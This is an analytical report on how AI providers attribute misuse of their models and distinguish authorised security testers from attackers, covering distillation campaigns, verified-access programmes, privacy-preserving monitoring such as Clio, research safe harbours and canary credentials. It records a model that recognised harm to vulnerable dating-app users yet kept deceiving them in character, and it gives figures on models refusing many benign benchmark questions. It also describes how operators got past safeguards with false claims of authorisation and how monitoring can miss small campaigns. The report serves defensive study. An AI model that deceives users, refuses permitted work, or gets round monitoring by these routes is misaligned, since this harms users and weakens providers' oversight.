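The strongest evidence in the case reports comes from comparing accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It gave an example of the kind of prompt they sent, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Many honest customers might write something similar. Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

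Anthropic used different evidence to identify each company. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, which suggested load balancing. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the coordination harder to detect, but its request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, and other companies that had observed the same actors confirmed some of them.

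None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Just Security notes that OpenAI separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, so a second company's records give the accusation against DeepSeek some support. But both accusers compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips. Outsiders also can't check the payment records or request details. The claim that the accounts worked together seems much safer than any claim about who at each company ordered the work.

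Concealment and coordination together are a better sign of a user's purpose than volume. Repetition alone would be a poor test because, as Lee points out, a researcher can resemble a distillation attacker: anyone who measures a model's abilities may send it thousands of questions from one template. But a university has little reason to spread those questions over hundreds of accounts with false identities.

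Low request volume can make misuse look benign. Anthropic's September report describes a ten-day period in which Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day, too few to trigger any sensible rate limit. At its peak, a campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. Alibaba's software also added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and a provider can easily search other accounts for a template like that.

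In Moonshot's case, the same traffic served both the customers' purposes and Moonshot's own, which an investigator might mistake for a single purpose. The people who wrote the prompts thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model and did not know that Claude was answering. One was an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company. Another, who Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, wanted to know whether a person under video surveillance was behaving abnormally. Moonshot wanted to keep customers and, at least for some of the exchanges, to collect training data. An investigator can find evidence of the customers' purposes in the text and of Moonshot's in the network of accounts.

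Shared infrastructure can also mislead. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three bought access from the same proxy services. An analyst who grouped accounts by network address alone would have treated the three companies as one. Grouping accounts this way can also miss real connections. Anthropic found people connected with an Iranian opposition movement who followed the same written playbook on one shared agent platform. Their accounts had no infrastructure in common, so only the text linked them.

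### How certain the attributions are

Anthropic gives confidence levels for some of its attributions, and these vary more than one would expect from headlines about the cases. The table includes the three best-known cases and some less certain ones from the September report.

| Case | What pointed to the actor | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Sustained activity against many targets | A Chinese state-sponsored group; the report does not set out the grounds |
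| Copying of Claude, February 2026 | Shared payments, synchronised traffic, request details | Three named companies, high confidence |
| Stolen model access, November 2026 | Sudden charges, unfamiliar services switched on | Various financially motivated groups |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | An instruction file naming senior officials as recipients | United Arab Emirates officials, high confidence |
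| Briefings on Chinese dissidents | Standard government formats, shared infrastructure | One operator behind two sets of accounts, high confidence; a government contractor, medium confidence |
| Recruitment among Uyghurs in Syria | Working language, choice of targets | A contractor for Chinese state security, low confidence |
| Design of an anti-torpedo weapon | The documents themselves | No specific organisation |

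In the case of the briefings on dissidents, Anthropic was more confident that one operator ran both sets of accounts than it was about who employed that operator. Logs are good at showing that accounts belong together, because the evidence is in the records. An employer's name has to come from something the sender wrote or from an outside source, and senders can exaggerate. The Russian drone team, for example, claimed to have funding from the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this.

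Some investigations began with outside tips. The one in the Central African Republic followed a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. Another, into fake grassroots posts in Kenya, followed a tip from OpenAI about people who had returned to its platform after an earlier ban. These cases show investigators cooperating successfully, but they are poor evidence that the logs alone would have been enough to identify the users' purpose.

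### Why a stated purpose is weak evidence

The operators in the 2025 espionage case told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing. The claim got them past the model's training for long enough to launch the campaign. A claim like this can still be evidence, and a likelihood ratio measures how much:

likelihood ratio = share of honest testers who make the claim ÷ share of impostors who make it.

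A claim of permission multiplies the odds that a sender is honest by the share of honest testers who mention permission divided by the share of impostors who do. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published these shares, so the figures here are invented. If four in five people who ask for help attacking a live system are honest testers, the odds before reading the claim are 4 to 1. If 60% of honest testers mention permission and 40% of impostors do, the ratio is 1.5. The claim then raises the odds to 6 to 1, and the probability that the sender is honest from 80% to 86%.

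Making the claim takes impostors no effort, so once they learn that it works, perhaps 90% will make it, while many honest testers still won't think to. The ratio then falls to 0.67, and the claim counts slightly against the sender. The table compares this with evidence that is harder to fake, with each row starting from the same 80%.

| Evidence | Honest testers | Impostors | Ratio | Chance of honesty afterwards |
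|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims permission, before impostors learn that it helps | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Claims permission, after they learn | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 73% |
| Target's owner confirms the test to the provider | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 99.8% |
| Sorts the target's data by intelligence value | 0.1% | 20% | 0.005 | 2% |

Later behaviour can easily outweigh a claim of permission. If a sender made the claim and then sorted the data, the claim would raise the chance that they were honest from 2% to about 3%, even at the more generous ratio of 1.5. Repeating the claim adds almost no evidence, because someone willing to make it once will make it again, and a program may insert it in every session. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 each time would eventually make anyone using such a template look almost certainly honest.

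Confirmation from the target's owner is strong evidence because the sender doesn't control it, and verified-access programmes try to provide that kind of evidence in advance. Real credentials are not conclusive, because someone who does legitimate security work may still be doing something else in the logged activity. A ShinyHunters associate claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. If that is true, a check of bounty records would have identified this person as a genuine, paid security researcher. Two operators in a Chinese espionage group were university students, and one of them had been an intern at a security company.

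### Judging the answer instead of the sender

OpenAI has proposed a way to avoid much of this guesswork. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that a model often can't tell from a prompt what the user intends, so training should focus on whether the answer is safe. Older training taught models to either answer a request fully or refuse it. OpenAI's method, introduced with GPT-5, multiplies a score for the answer's helpfulness by a score for its safety, so an answer with a safety score of zero earns no reward, however helpful it is. A model can still earn a reward by giving general information and leaving out the dangerous details.

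Somebody who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a certain firework mixture may be preparing a display or a bomb. A model trained in the older way, to refuse harmful requests, has to guess which, and a wrong guess either insults a technician or helps a bomber. A model trained with the newer method would give both users the same answer, perhaps safety principles and a suggestion to consult the manufacturer's data, but no recipe. OpenAI's researchers reported that models trained this way were more helpful than models trained to refuse and that their mistakes were less severe, with the clearest safety gains on dual-use questions.

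Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use areas. In one case, its output controls worked without any finding about intent. A researcher planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals, and Anthropic's classifiers, which block such content regardless of who asks for it, confined the work to the company's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that the researcher received mostly clerical help.

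Campaigns are much harder for this approach, because answers that are each safe can add up to harm. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, in conversations with at least 25,000 real users over two weeks in April 2026. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users for messages. Each reply was ordinary flirtation, and a single exchange showed neither the deception nor the charges. In a few sampled conversations, including some with users who disclosed serious illness, the model's reasoning did identify the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

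The same is true of distillation, where every answer may be correct and harmless, and of the espionage case, where a command to scan a network is safe or harmful depending on who owns the network. Even a perfect judge of individual answers would have approved much of this material. So OpenAI's argument is persuasive about what a model should write in reply to one ambiguous prompt. But a provider with weeks of records from related accounts may still be able to infer intent, and OpenAI's own investigators look for patterns across accounts and over time.

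Campaign evidence, by contrast, often arrives late. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform ran on local computers with a local model, so the ban stopped further design work but did not affect the finished product. The Yemeni group had likewise already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude. Judging the output can limit the harm before anyone knows who the sender is, but it gives an honest tester the same incomplete answer as an impostor.

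Determined users can also switch to other models. A platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic offers no service began using more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, which had stricter safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and one from another American company. Either change could appear in Anthropic's logs as a fall in hostile interest.

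### Finding patterns without reading the chats

*Clio* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a way to look for campaigns that reduces the need for staff to read large numbers of private conversations. A model summarises each conversation, and software groups similar summaries. A model then writes a title and description for each group, leaving out private details, and arranges the groups into broader topics. The system drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, so an analyst sees a topic such as "writing marketing copy" rather than an individual's chat.

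The method can find coordination that a filter would miss. Anthropic reported that it had used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. The pattern across accounts broke the company's rules, even though no single conversation did. Clio also doesn't need a list of known attacks, because it forms its groups from the traffic itself.

The system can miss small campaigns. If it showed only groups with at least 50 accounts, the Bangladeshi operator's 29 accounts would either disappear or end up in a larger group about Bengali news, alongside real journalists. The Malian consultant had only one account. Lowering the threshold would reveal more such people but would also make it easier to recognise an innocent user from a description. Anthropic allowed its safety staff to move from a suspicious group to the accounts inside it for further review, which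 makes it possible to identify someone again but gives up some of the privacy.

*Urania* (2025), a similar system proposed by Google researchers, makes this trade-off precise with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the published result. In its basic form, removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the designer chooses ε. This limits the likelihood ratio, so with ε = 1 the published result can change the odds that a particular conversation was in the data by a factor of at most about 2.7. For ten conversations together, the limit is e^10, or about 22,000, which is too loose to protect them much. Large campaigns can therefore show up in the results, while a lone sender stays hidden, whether innocent or not.

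OpenAI's and Anthropic's compromises for businesses pass on warnings without the text. That has a different drawback, because the evidence for an attribution is often in the text. Anthropic tied three influence operations to Iranian state institutions partly because the operators repeatedly named their employers and roles in conversation. An alert that read "coordinated political content, three accounts" would have supported a ban but not that attribution.

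The virologists' platform normally sent its customers' requests through a service that kept no content, so there was usually no text to examine. Anthropic began investigating when its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The proposed site was a military research institute, which increased the company's concern. The platform's developers had also used Claude through accounts outside the zero-retention service, where they referred to academic researchers as customers. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that retained nothing.

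Limits on reading prompts therefore hinder some investigations more than others. Anthropic could have detected much of DeepSeek's copying from payments and timing, without reading a prompt. But it could hardly have used those signals to distinguish the orthopoxvirus researcher from the reseller's other customers, because they all shared one account.

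## How can authorised testers be recognised?

Testers can declare themselves before starting work by registering an account, a key or a network address with the AI provider, which can then leave that traffic out of its count of attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes of this kind for security professionals. Registration is good evidence of who a tester is but much weaker evidence that a particular test has permission, and it does not identify testers who never register.

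### Marking a test in advance

Suppose the software firm whose login code reached the model at 02:14 had hired a testing company, and both wanted the provider to know. The simplest arrangement is to run the tests from a separate account, or a separate compartment of one. Anthropic calls these compartments workspaces, and API customers can switch on its security-testing access in any workspace except the default one. OpenAI has a similar rule for what it calls projects. Requests from the test workspace then carry a label, so nobody has to infer their purpose from the text. The label is reliable only if testers always use that workspace and other developers don't use it to get fewer refusals.

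A key reserved for testing ties a request to the right workspace, but shows only that the sender has the key. Providers make keys expire to limit the damage if one is stolen. For its entry-level tier, Anthropic accepts only API keys that last seven days or less, and it will stop accepting API keys altogether on 15 December 2026. It recommends replacing them with a system in which the customer's own systems confirm a program's identity and the program then gets short-lived credentials.

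The provider can also register customers' network addresses. OpenAI requires customers of GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work, to send their requests from an address on an approved list. A match is good evidence that the traffic left through the customer's network. But an intruder inside that network would also match, and a tester working from a client's office might not.

A tag on each request is more precise than a label on the whole account. OpenAI's API has a setting that a customer can fill in with "daybreak_blue", "daybreak_red" or "standard". The first two are tiers of Daybreak, its verified-access programme. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the setting works only with the key of an approved project, so although anyone can type those words, the setting is far better evidence than the word "authorized" in a client name. On some earlier models, OpenAI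 gave untagged requests the highest tier the customer had, so ordinary work could be treated like a tester's. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, untagged requests get standard treatment, which makes the tag more informative.

A digital signature would be stronger evidence still. The tester's software computes a code from the request and a secret key, and the provider checks the code with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key approved exactly that text, but not what they intend to do with the answer. If the signed text includes the time, the provider can also reject copies sent later.

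The two sides can also agree on a test window, such as five working days in March. Activity outside the window is a good reason to phone the customer. Timing within the window is only weak evidence that the activity is authorised, since an intruder who acted at a random time in a 30-day month would have a one-in-six chance of falling within a five-day window, and one who had read the firm's email could deliberately act during it.

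### What the verified-access programmes require

OpenAI began its programme in February 2026 and expanded it in April. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) describes the expansion as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them, and reports that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three tiers in October. The table gives the main terms of both programmes.

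| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individual approval covers one person |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | 25 users |
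| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Malware analysis, code review, checking patches | Standard safeguards on the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |

Individuals have to prove their identity. Anthropic asks for an original government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. OpenAI also checks identity and requires a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in. These checks tie an account to a real person but don't show what that person plans to do.

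Anthropic asks more of organisations that want to do offensive work. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation, full membership of an international association of incident-response teams, or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm that has none of these must have been registered as a business for at least a year and have two certified testers, public information about its services, and a redacted contract, report or client reference. These qualifications are evidence of competence and reputation. In-house and government teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the confirmation comes from the applicant. Anthropic's published terms do not describe a check with the target's owner before each test.

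Permission from the target's owner is also different from permission from the AI provider. Anthropic's ordinary approval covers a company's own systems and independent bug hunting, but work for clients needs a separate approval. A firm with a signed client contract and Red Team Access would still break the programme's terms if it lacked that second approval. An operator who counted every breach of the terms as an attack would count this firm's work as one, even though the target's owner had consented.

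Verified users are still monitored, and some activity remains off limits to them. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, among other activity, in every tier. It also requires data retention from participants unless they have an exemption, and by default wants staff to be able to review automated warnings. In May 2026 OpenAI still blocked verified users from stealing credentials and deploying malware, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*.

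OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes further automated monitoring of its specialised models. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, the customer can temporarily lose access and must contact support to get it back in less than seven days. If the customer uses the per-user identifiers that OpenAI recommends, only the user concerned may lose access, after warnings and human review. OpenAI accepts that these systems may sometimes flag legitimate research, so a count of restricted accounts could include verified testers.

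### How often do safeguards stop professionals?

The published figures do not directly show how authorised testers can be recognised. Anthropic reported that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, diverted requests to a less capable model in under 5% of all sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified diversions, so it is only an upper limit on false alarms. It is also an average over all users. If security professionals accounted for one session in a hundred, the safeguards could have diverted requests in every one of their sessions and the overall rate could still have been under 5%.

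Kelly, on the blog of the software company Waxell, quotes a later statement from Anthropic that users of its programming agent could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Kelly restates this as 60% fewer false positives, which does not follow, because some interventions are correct. Anthropic had also changed the rules to let the model look for software flaws, so some of the drop presumably came from permitting more work. Anthropic also reports overturning 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, but that total covers users of every kind.

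Tests by outsiders show more clearly what happens to undeclared testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of hard academic questions. The testing company Vals AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, with an older model answering any questions that Fable 5 refused. The combined score was 93.18%, but it fell to 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The difference consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and the older model got right, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37% of the set. None of these tests was an attack, but a provider that treated each refusal as a hostile request would have recorded a burst of attacks from Vals AI.

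Professionals can also lose their verified status for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, one user describes how their approved access worked until 18 August and disappeared the next day. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another user reports losing access one day after approval. Forum complaints are poor evidence of how often this happens, but they show that the lack of verified status is weak evidence against a sender.

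### Researchers without a contract

Many people who test AI models have no client and no agreement with the provider. An academic may look for jailbreaks to publish, which the provider's terms may forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. The paper withheld most details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check how many cases there were or what prompted them.

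They describe one case, in which the image generator Midjourney repeatedly suspended the accounts of an artist who had shown that it reproduced copyrighted material. The suspensions came without warning or explanation and cost the artist hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also blocked credit cards and e-mail addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. A researcher who gets round such a block with a different card and address will look like a banned abuser who has come back, so a suspension can create some of the evidence that seems to justify another.

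Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of protection, which they call safe harbours. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to penalise their accounts. They sketched how the second could work:

1. The researcher registers a name, institution, API key, timetable and research focus, along with the forbidden topics the work will touch.
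2. If a detector later flags the account, the company looks for a registration. If there is none, it can suspend the account.
3. If there is one, the company checks that the institution is a recognised one, that the flagged requests fit the stated topics and dates, and that the researcher has not broken the reporting rules.
4. If doubts remain, the company can suspend the account and contact the institution or the person supervising the work. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and within a fixed time such as 30 days.

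The call to the institution helps most in judging purpose, because an impostor would need an accomplice there. The scheme works less well for people without a recognised institution, who could still be suspended. Longpre and colleagues also suggested letting universities and non-profit bodies approve their own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse of their keys. This would help some outsiders, and the company would not have to judge its own critics.

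Longpre and colleagues argue that safe harbours would not help malicious users, since protection depends on conduct that a reviewer can examine afterwards. This is persuasive for protection from lawsuits, because a company can still sue someone who turns out to have lied, but less so for protection from account suspension, because the company cannot take back a dangerous answer. They acknowledge that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

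Providers adopted these ideas slowly. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the scope remained somewhat ambiguous. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025 and found substantial variation, so one provider could accept an experiment that violates another's terms.

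In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. An organisation that adopts it commits to treating good-faith research as authorised, exempting it from conflicting terms of service and taking no legal action over it. HackerOne cites several earlier proposals as a basis, including *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper on how outsiders should report flaws in AI systems. HackerOne also advises that the organisation may not withdraw protection retroactively and should not be the sole judge of good faith. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that Anthropic and Meta reserved that judgment for themselves.

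Each organisation has to opt in, and the protection covers only AI systems that it owns or controls. A researcher who tests a shop's chatbot with the shop's permission may therefore have no protection from the company that supplies the chatbot's model. That company's log would show jailbreak attempts made with the shop's API key.

A legal safe harbour also does little to help operators read logs. HackerOne recommends that protection apply automatically, without requiring researchers to accept terms first. This is sensible for researchers, who may not know at the start whether they will find anything, but the operator might learn about a test only when the report arrives. Requiring registration would give the operator better information, but fewer researchers would be protected.

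### Recognising tests by their text

An operator can also look for prompts that testers are known to use. Researchers publish sets of dangerous requests for measuring how often a model refuses, and several free programs automate attacks. Garak, an open-source scanner that Nvidia maintains, tries known jailbreaks and encoding tricks. Microsoft's PyRIT can convert a starting prompt into other forms, such as Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Promptfoo tests applications built on language models and can generate attacks suited to each one.

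The operator can easily match the fixed prompts by storing a short numerical fingerprint of each public prompt and comparing every incoming request with the list. Changing one comma defeats an exact fingerprint, so a more tolerant version splits texts into overlapping runs of words and measures how many they share. The operator has to decode Base64 and similar disguises before comparing. These methods work poorly on prompts that a model has newly written for one target, so they mainly find testers who use the tools' stock prompts.

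A match identifies the source of the text, much as the number 54321 identified ZMap, but criminals can download the same files. Someone who wants a working jailbreak might well start with a free program that tries hundreds. The sender's next actions are more informative. A tester measuring refusals usually runs the whole set, even after an item succeeds, and uses the answers only for scoring. An attacker is more likely to stop at the first jailbreak that works and then use it for something else. But the attacker can use it from another account, and the account that ran the scan will then look just like a tester's.

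It is reasonable to use a match with a public prompt set as a label in the statistics, but dangerous to use it as permission. If a provider let through every request from a public set of dangerous prompts, anyone could copy a prompt from the set and get the answer. An exemption for harmless sets such as GPQA Diamond carries much less risk if it applies only to exact copies. Otherwise, someone could add a dangerous question to the end of a familiar one.

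### When a declared tester misleads

A forged identity is the most obvious way to abuse a verification programme. The ARTEX operators' deepfakes failed, which suggests that photo checks have some value. A patient criminal could instead buy a dormant company to meet a minimum business age, though certified staff and client references would be harder to obtain. OpenAI says in its application form that it doesn't expect its measures to prevent all misuse. No identity check would exclude a real security researcher who also commits crimes, and the extortionist who claimed to have earned bug bounties may have been one.

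A tester's account is a more attractive target for thieves than an ordinary one, because it gets fewer refusals and carries a label that makes its traffic look benign. Anthropic therefore requires organisations with Red Team Access to attest that they use phishing-resistant sign-in, control their devices and run background checks. Expiring keys help less than they seem to, because a key that lasts seven days would still give a thief plenty of time. In one of Google's cases, a thief ran up a huge bill for calls within hours.

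The hardest failure to detect is a genuine tester going beyond the agreed scope. Suppose the contract covers a firm's web shop, and the tester moves on to its payroll server. The account, key, address, tag and dates are still correct, and only a check against the list of permitted targets would reveal the problem. OpenAI states that its approval does not set the scope of an engagement. It advises customers whose agents can take sensitive actions to compare each proposed action with the approved scope, hold ambiguous ones for human review, and block the action if no review is possible. This can work well, but the customer runs the check and keeps the records. Some of OpenAI's partner firms may accept tighter rules, since Pipeline reports that the safeguards in those engagements can include a defined testing scope.

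### Why the declared count is a lower bound

An operator who knows the registered testers may be tempted to subtract their sessions and call the rest attacks. Let D be the number of probing sessions from registered testers, F the number of those that were in fact hostile, and U the number of benign probing sessions from everybody else. The true number of benign probing sessions, B, is then

B = D − F + U.

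U can't be less than zero, so B is at least D − F. If a day's log contains 1,000 probing sessions and attributes 120 to registered testers, but three of those came from a thief with a stolen session, at least 117 were benign. Any number of the other 880 could also be benign. If investigators establish that 200 of them were hostile, the benign total lies between 117 and 797. The operator can't safely use D alone as a lower bound without some idea of F.

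U is probably large. It includes students, companies running public test sets, researchers protected by a safe harbour that needs no registration, people whose verified status has lapsed, and professionals waiting for approval. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. Even approved testers can end up in U if they do some of their work from an ordinary account, or if they forget to switch on the request tag where the operator relies on it.

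Changes over time can mislead too. If a recruitment drive raised the number of registered sessions from 120 to 360 while the same people sent the same requests, the remainder would fall from 880 to 640. A report that counted the remainder as attacks would show a 27% drop caused entirely by the added registrations.

An operator can raise the lower bound by looking for testers who have not registered. Anand and colleagues found about six times as many acknowledged scanners by searching machine names. An AI provider could search for accounts with the e-mail domains of universities and security firms, then ask some of the holders what they were doing. It should not multiply its own list by six, because that ratio describes organisations that scan openly from many machines, and a student trying a jailbreak from a personal account has no such domain to find.

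## Can an operator learn a sender's purpose by how it responds?

An operator can judge unregistered testers only by their behaviour, and a first request shows very little of it. Senders with different purposes may all open with the question about American states that Stevens found in a decoy's log, and differ only in what they do after a model answers. An operator who replies can therefore collect evidence that never appears in a passive log.

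How much the operator learns depends on the model's reply. Suppose someone pastes in login code and asks for a way past the password check, and the model offers corrected code instead. A developer will probably take it. An intruder will probably ask for the exploit again, but so will a hired tester whose client wants proof that the flaw is real. The offer helps distinguish the developer from the other two, but not the tester from the intruder. A sender's next step is evidence of hostile purpose only if hostile senders take it more often than honest senders who got the same reply.

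### Answering a scanner

Many Internet scanners work in two phases. A fast program first sends bare SYN packets to a huge number of addresses. If a machine answers, the scanner then opens an ordinary connection and makes its real request. A telescope that never answers records only the first phase. Conventional honeypots receive both phases but normally don't link the two.

Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2021), in *Spoki*, built a reactive telescope that does both. It works in four steps:

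1. Spoki answers a SYN packet sent to any port on any of its unused addresses.
2. It checks whether a scanning tool probably made the packet. The signs are ZMap's number 54321, a lack of the usual TCP options, or an unusually high time-to-live, the counter that limits how far a packet can travel.
3. If the same sender returns to the same address and port within ten minutes with a normal SYN packet, Spoki treats the two as one event.
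4. It completes the connection, records the first data the sender transmits and hangs up.

Response speed matters because scanners give up quickly. In early tests, replies that took longer than five seconds lost about 45% of the connections that would otherwise have completed.

The main deployment ran from April to June 2020 on one block of 256 addresses in the United States and another in Europe. After Hiesgen and colleagues removed known scanning projects such as Censys and Shodan, about 30% of the addresses that sent SYN packets returned for a second phase. Three-quarters of returning scanners came back within one second in the United States and three seconds in Europe. The table gives the outcomes of these second phases, 8.7 million in Europe and 7.9 million in the United States.

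| What the sender did on returning | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Did not complete the connection | 33.3% | 46.4% |
| Completed it but sent nothing | 24.5% | 22.4% |
| Sent data | 42.3% | 31.2% |
| Sent a command to download and run a program (included in the row above) | 0.5% | 1.8% |

A telescope that never replies would have recorded only a SYN packet in every row. The download commands are by far the best evidence of harm, because nobody needs to install a program on a stranger's machine to find out whether the machine is there. In a later four-month test, Hiesgen and colleagues fetched the programs and found 250 different files. VirusTotal, a malware database, already listed 65% of them and added another 17% later. The study classes the rest as benign because they never appeared in the database, but rare malware might not appear there either.

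Most of the data was less revealing. Plain requests for a web page, which a curious student might also send, made up 74% of the readable messages in Europe and 47% in the United States. GreyNoise classed 56% of the senders of data in Europe and 70% in the United States as malicious, compared with 38% and 35% of all scanners. That gap may be partly because GreyNoise runs decoys that also answer, so it has more evidence about senders who go on to a second phase.

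A reply can also be too brief to prompt the sender's next step. Telnet clients wait for the server to request a user name, and Spoki never does. About 30% of the two-phase scans targeted Telnet, but they sent almost no data, so a sender who meant to guess passwords looked the same as one who only wanted to read the greeting.

Another limitation is that Spoki matches the two phases by address. In *Enlightening the Darknets*, Soro, Favale and colleagues (2023) set up groups of addresses that responded to different degrees, and found that the senders who search for live machines typically differ from those who carry out the later stages of an attack. A scanner that stops sending after a reply may have passed the address that replied to another sender. An AI provider would likewise miss a link to misuse if it cleared an account that tested a jailbreak and left, while a second account used the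 jailbreak.

### Planted keys

A canary credential can link the two steps even if different machines carry them out, because the same key appears in both. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoys that served fake settings files containing Amazon cloud credentials. A rule attached to the credentials blocks anything useful, and any attempt to use them sends an alert.

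Over six days from 29 August 2026, six rented Google Cloud machines took 52 or 53 sets of credentials (the article gives both figures). They searched the places where programming tools keep AI keys, including files belonging to Claude and Cursor. Each run used between 43 and 473 forged client names. Many were the names of AI companies' crawlers, which collect web pages for search or training. The name of xAI's crawler, GrokBot, appeared in every run.

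A machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials on the first day. Ten seconds after the decoy issued a credential, the machine used it to send requests to Bedrock, Amazon's paid service for running AI models. It tried 19 times to use the cheapest text model. On 3 September a machine in Brussels tried once, also ten seconds after a theft. Amazon refused all 20 attempts. The article documents no attempts to use the credentials from this operator's other runs.

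GreyNoise studied similar forgeries between 28 July and 23 August, in which 824 addresses used the names of six AI crawlers. None of the addresses were in the ranges that the real crawlers' owners publish. The impostors requested credential files but never robots.txt, where a website states its rules for crawlers. Anthropic's real crawler requested robots.txt more than any other file. These findings are conclusive evidence that the names were false and good evidence that the impostors were trying to steal keys. But GreyNoise recorded only the requests, so it could not tell whether anyone obtained a file or used a key from one.

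Using a key is much stronger evidence of hostile purpose than asking for the file that contains it. A company that surveys leaked secrets has an honest reason to request the file, but running a model with the key would charge the owner for something the survey doesn't need. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the people who take a planted key are hostile, and that 30% of the hostile ones use it, compared with one in 1,000 of the others. The likelihood ratio for use is 300, which raises the probability of hostile purpose from 50% to 99.7%. If nobody uses the key, the ratio is 0.7 and the probability falls only to 41%.

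An honest researcher might still test a key to warn its owner, as Wiz presumably did with the example key on LiteLLM gateways. But the researcher would only need to ask Amazon whose key it is, so a request to run a model is harder to excuse. hrbrmstr suggests that the thieves may have been checking the keys before reselling them, looking for free computing, or finding out what else the keys would open. All three involve using somebody else's key without permission, so the attempts are good evidence of hostility even though the exact motive is unknown.

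Another group that took keys from the same decoys was presumably looking for accounts that could send spam. From different addresses than the thieves', it made 34 calls to Amazon in one second to check the account's e-mail quota and text-message settings. The thefts alone might not have distinguished this group from the one that wanted AI models.

Nobody used any of InferD's planted keys in eight weeks, but the arithmetic above shows that this is weak evidence about its visitors. The senders of the credential-collecting program never received a key, because InferD did not run the program. Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that planted keys produce evidence only once they circulate among people who steal keys, and suggest planting them where harvesting tools are known to operate.

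An AI provider could plant keys to its own service. If a prompt then arrived with one of those keys, the provider would know that somebody had taken the key. But it should be careful about blaming the sender, who may have bought access from a reseller without knowing where the key came from.

### Diverting suspects to a decoy model

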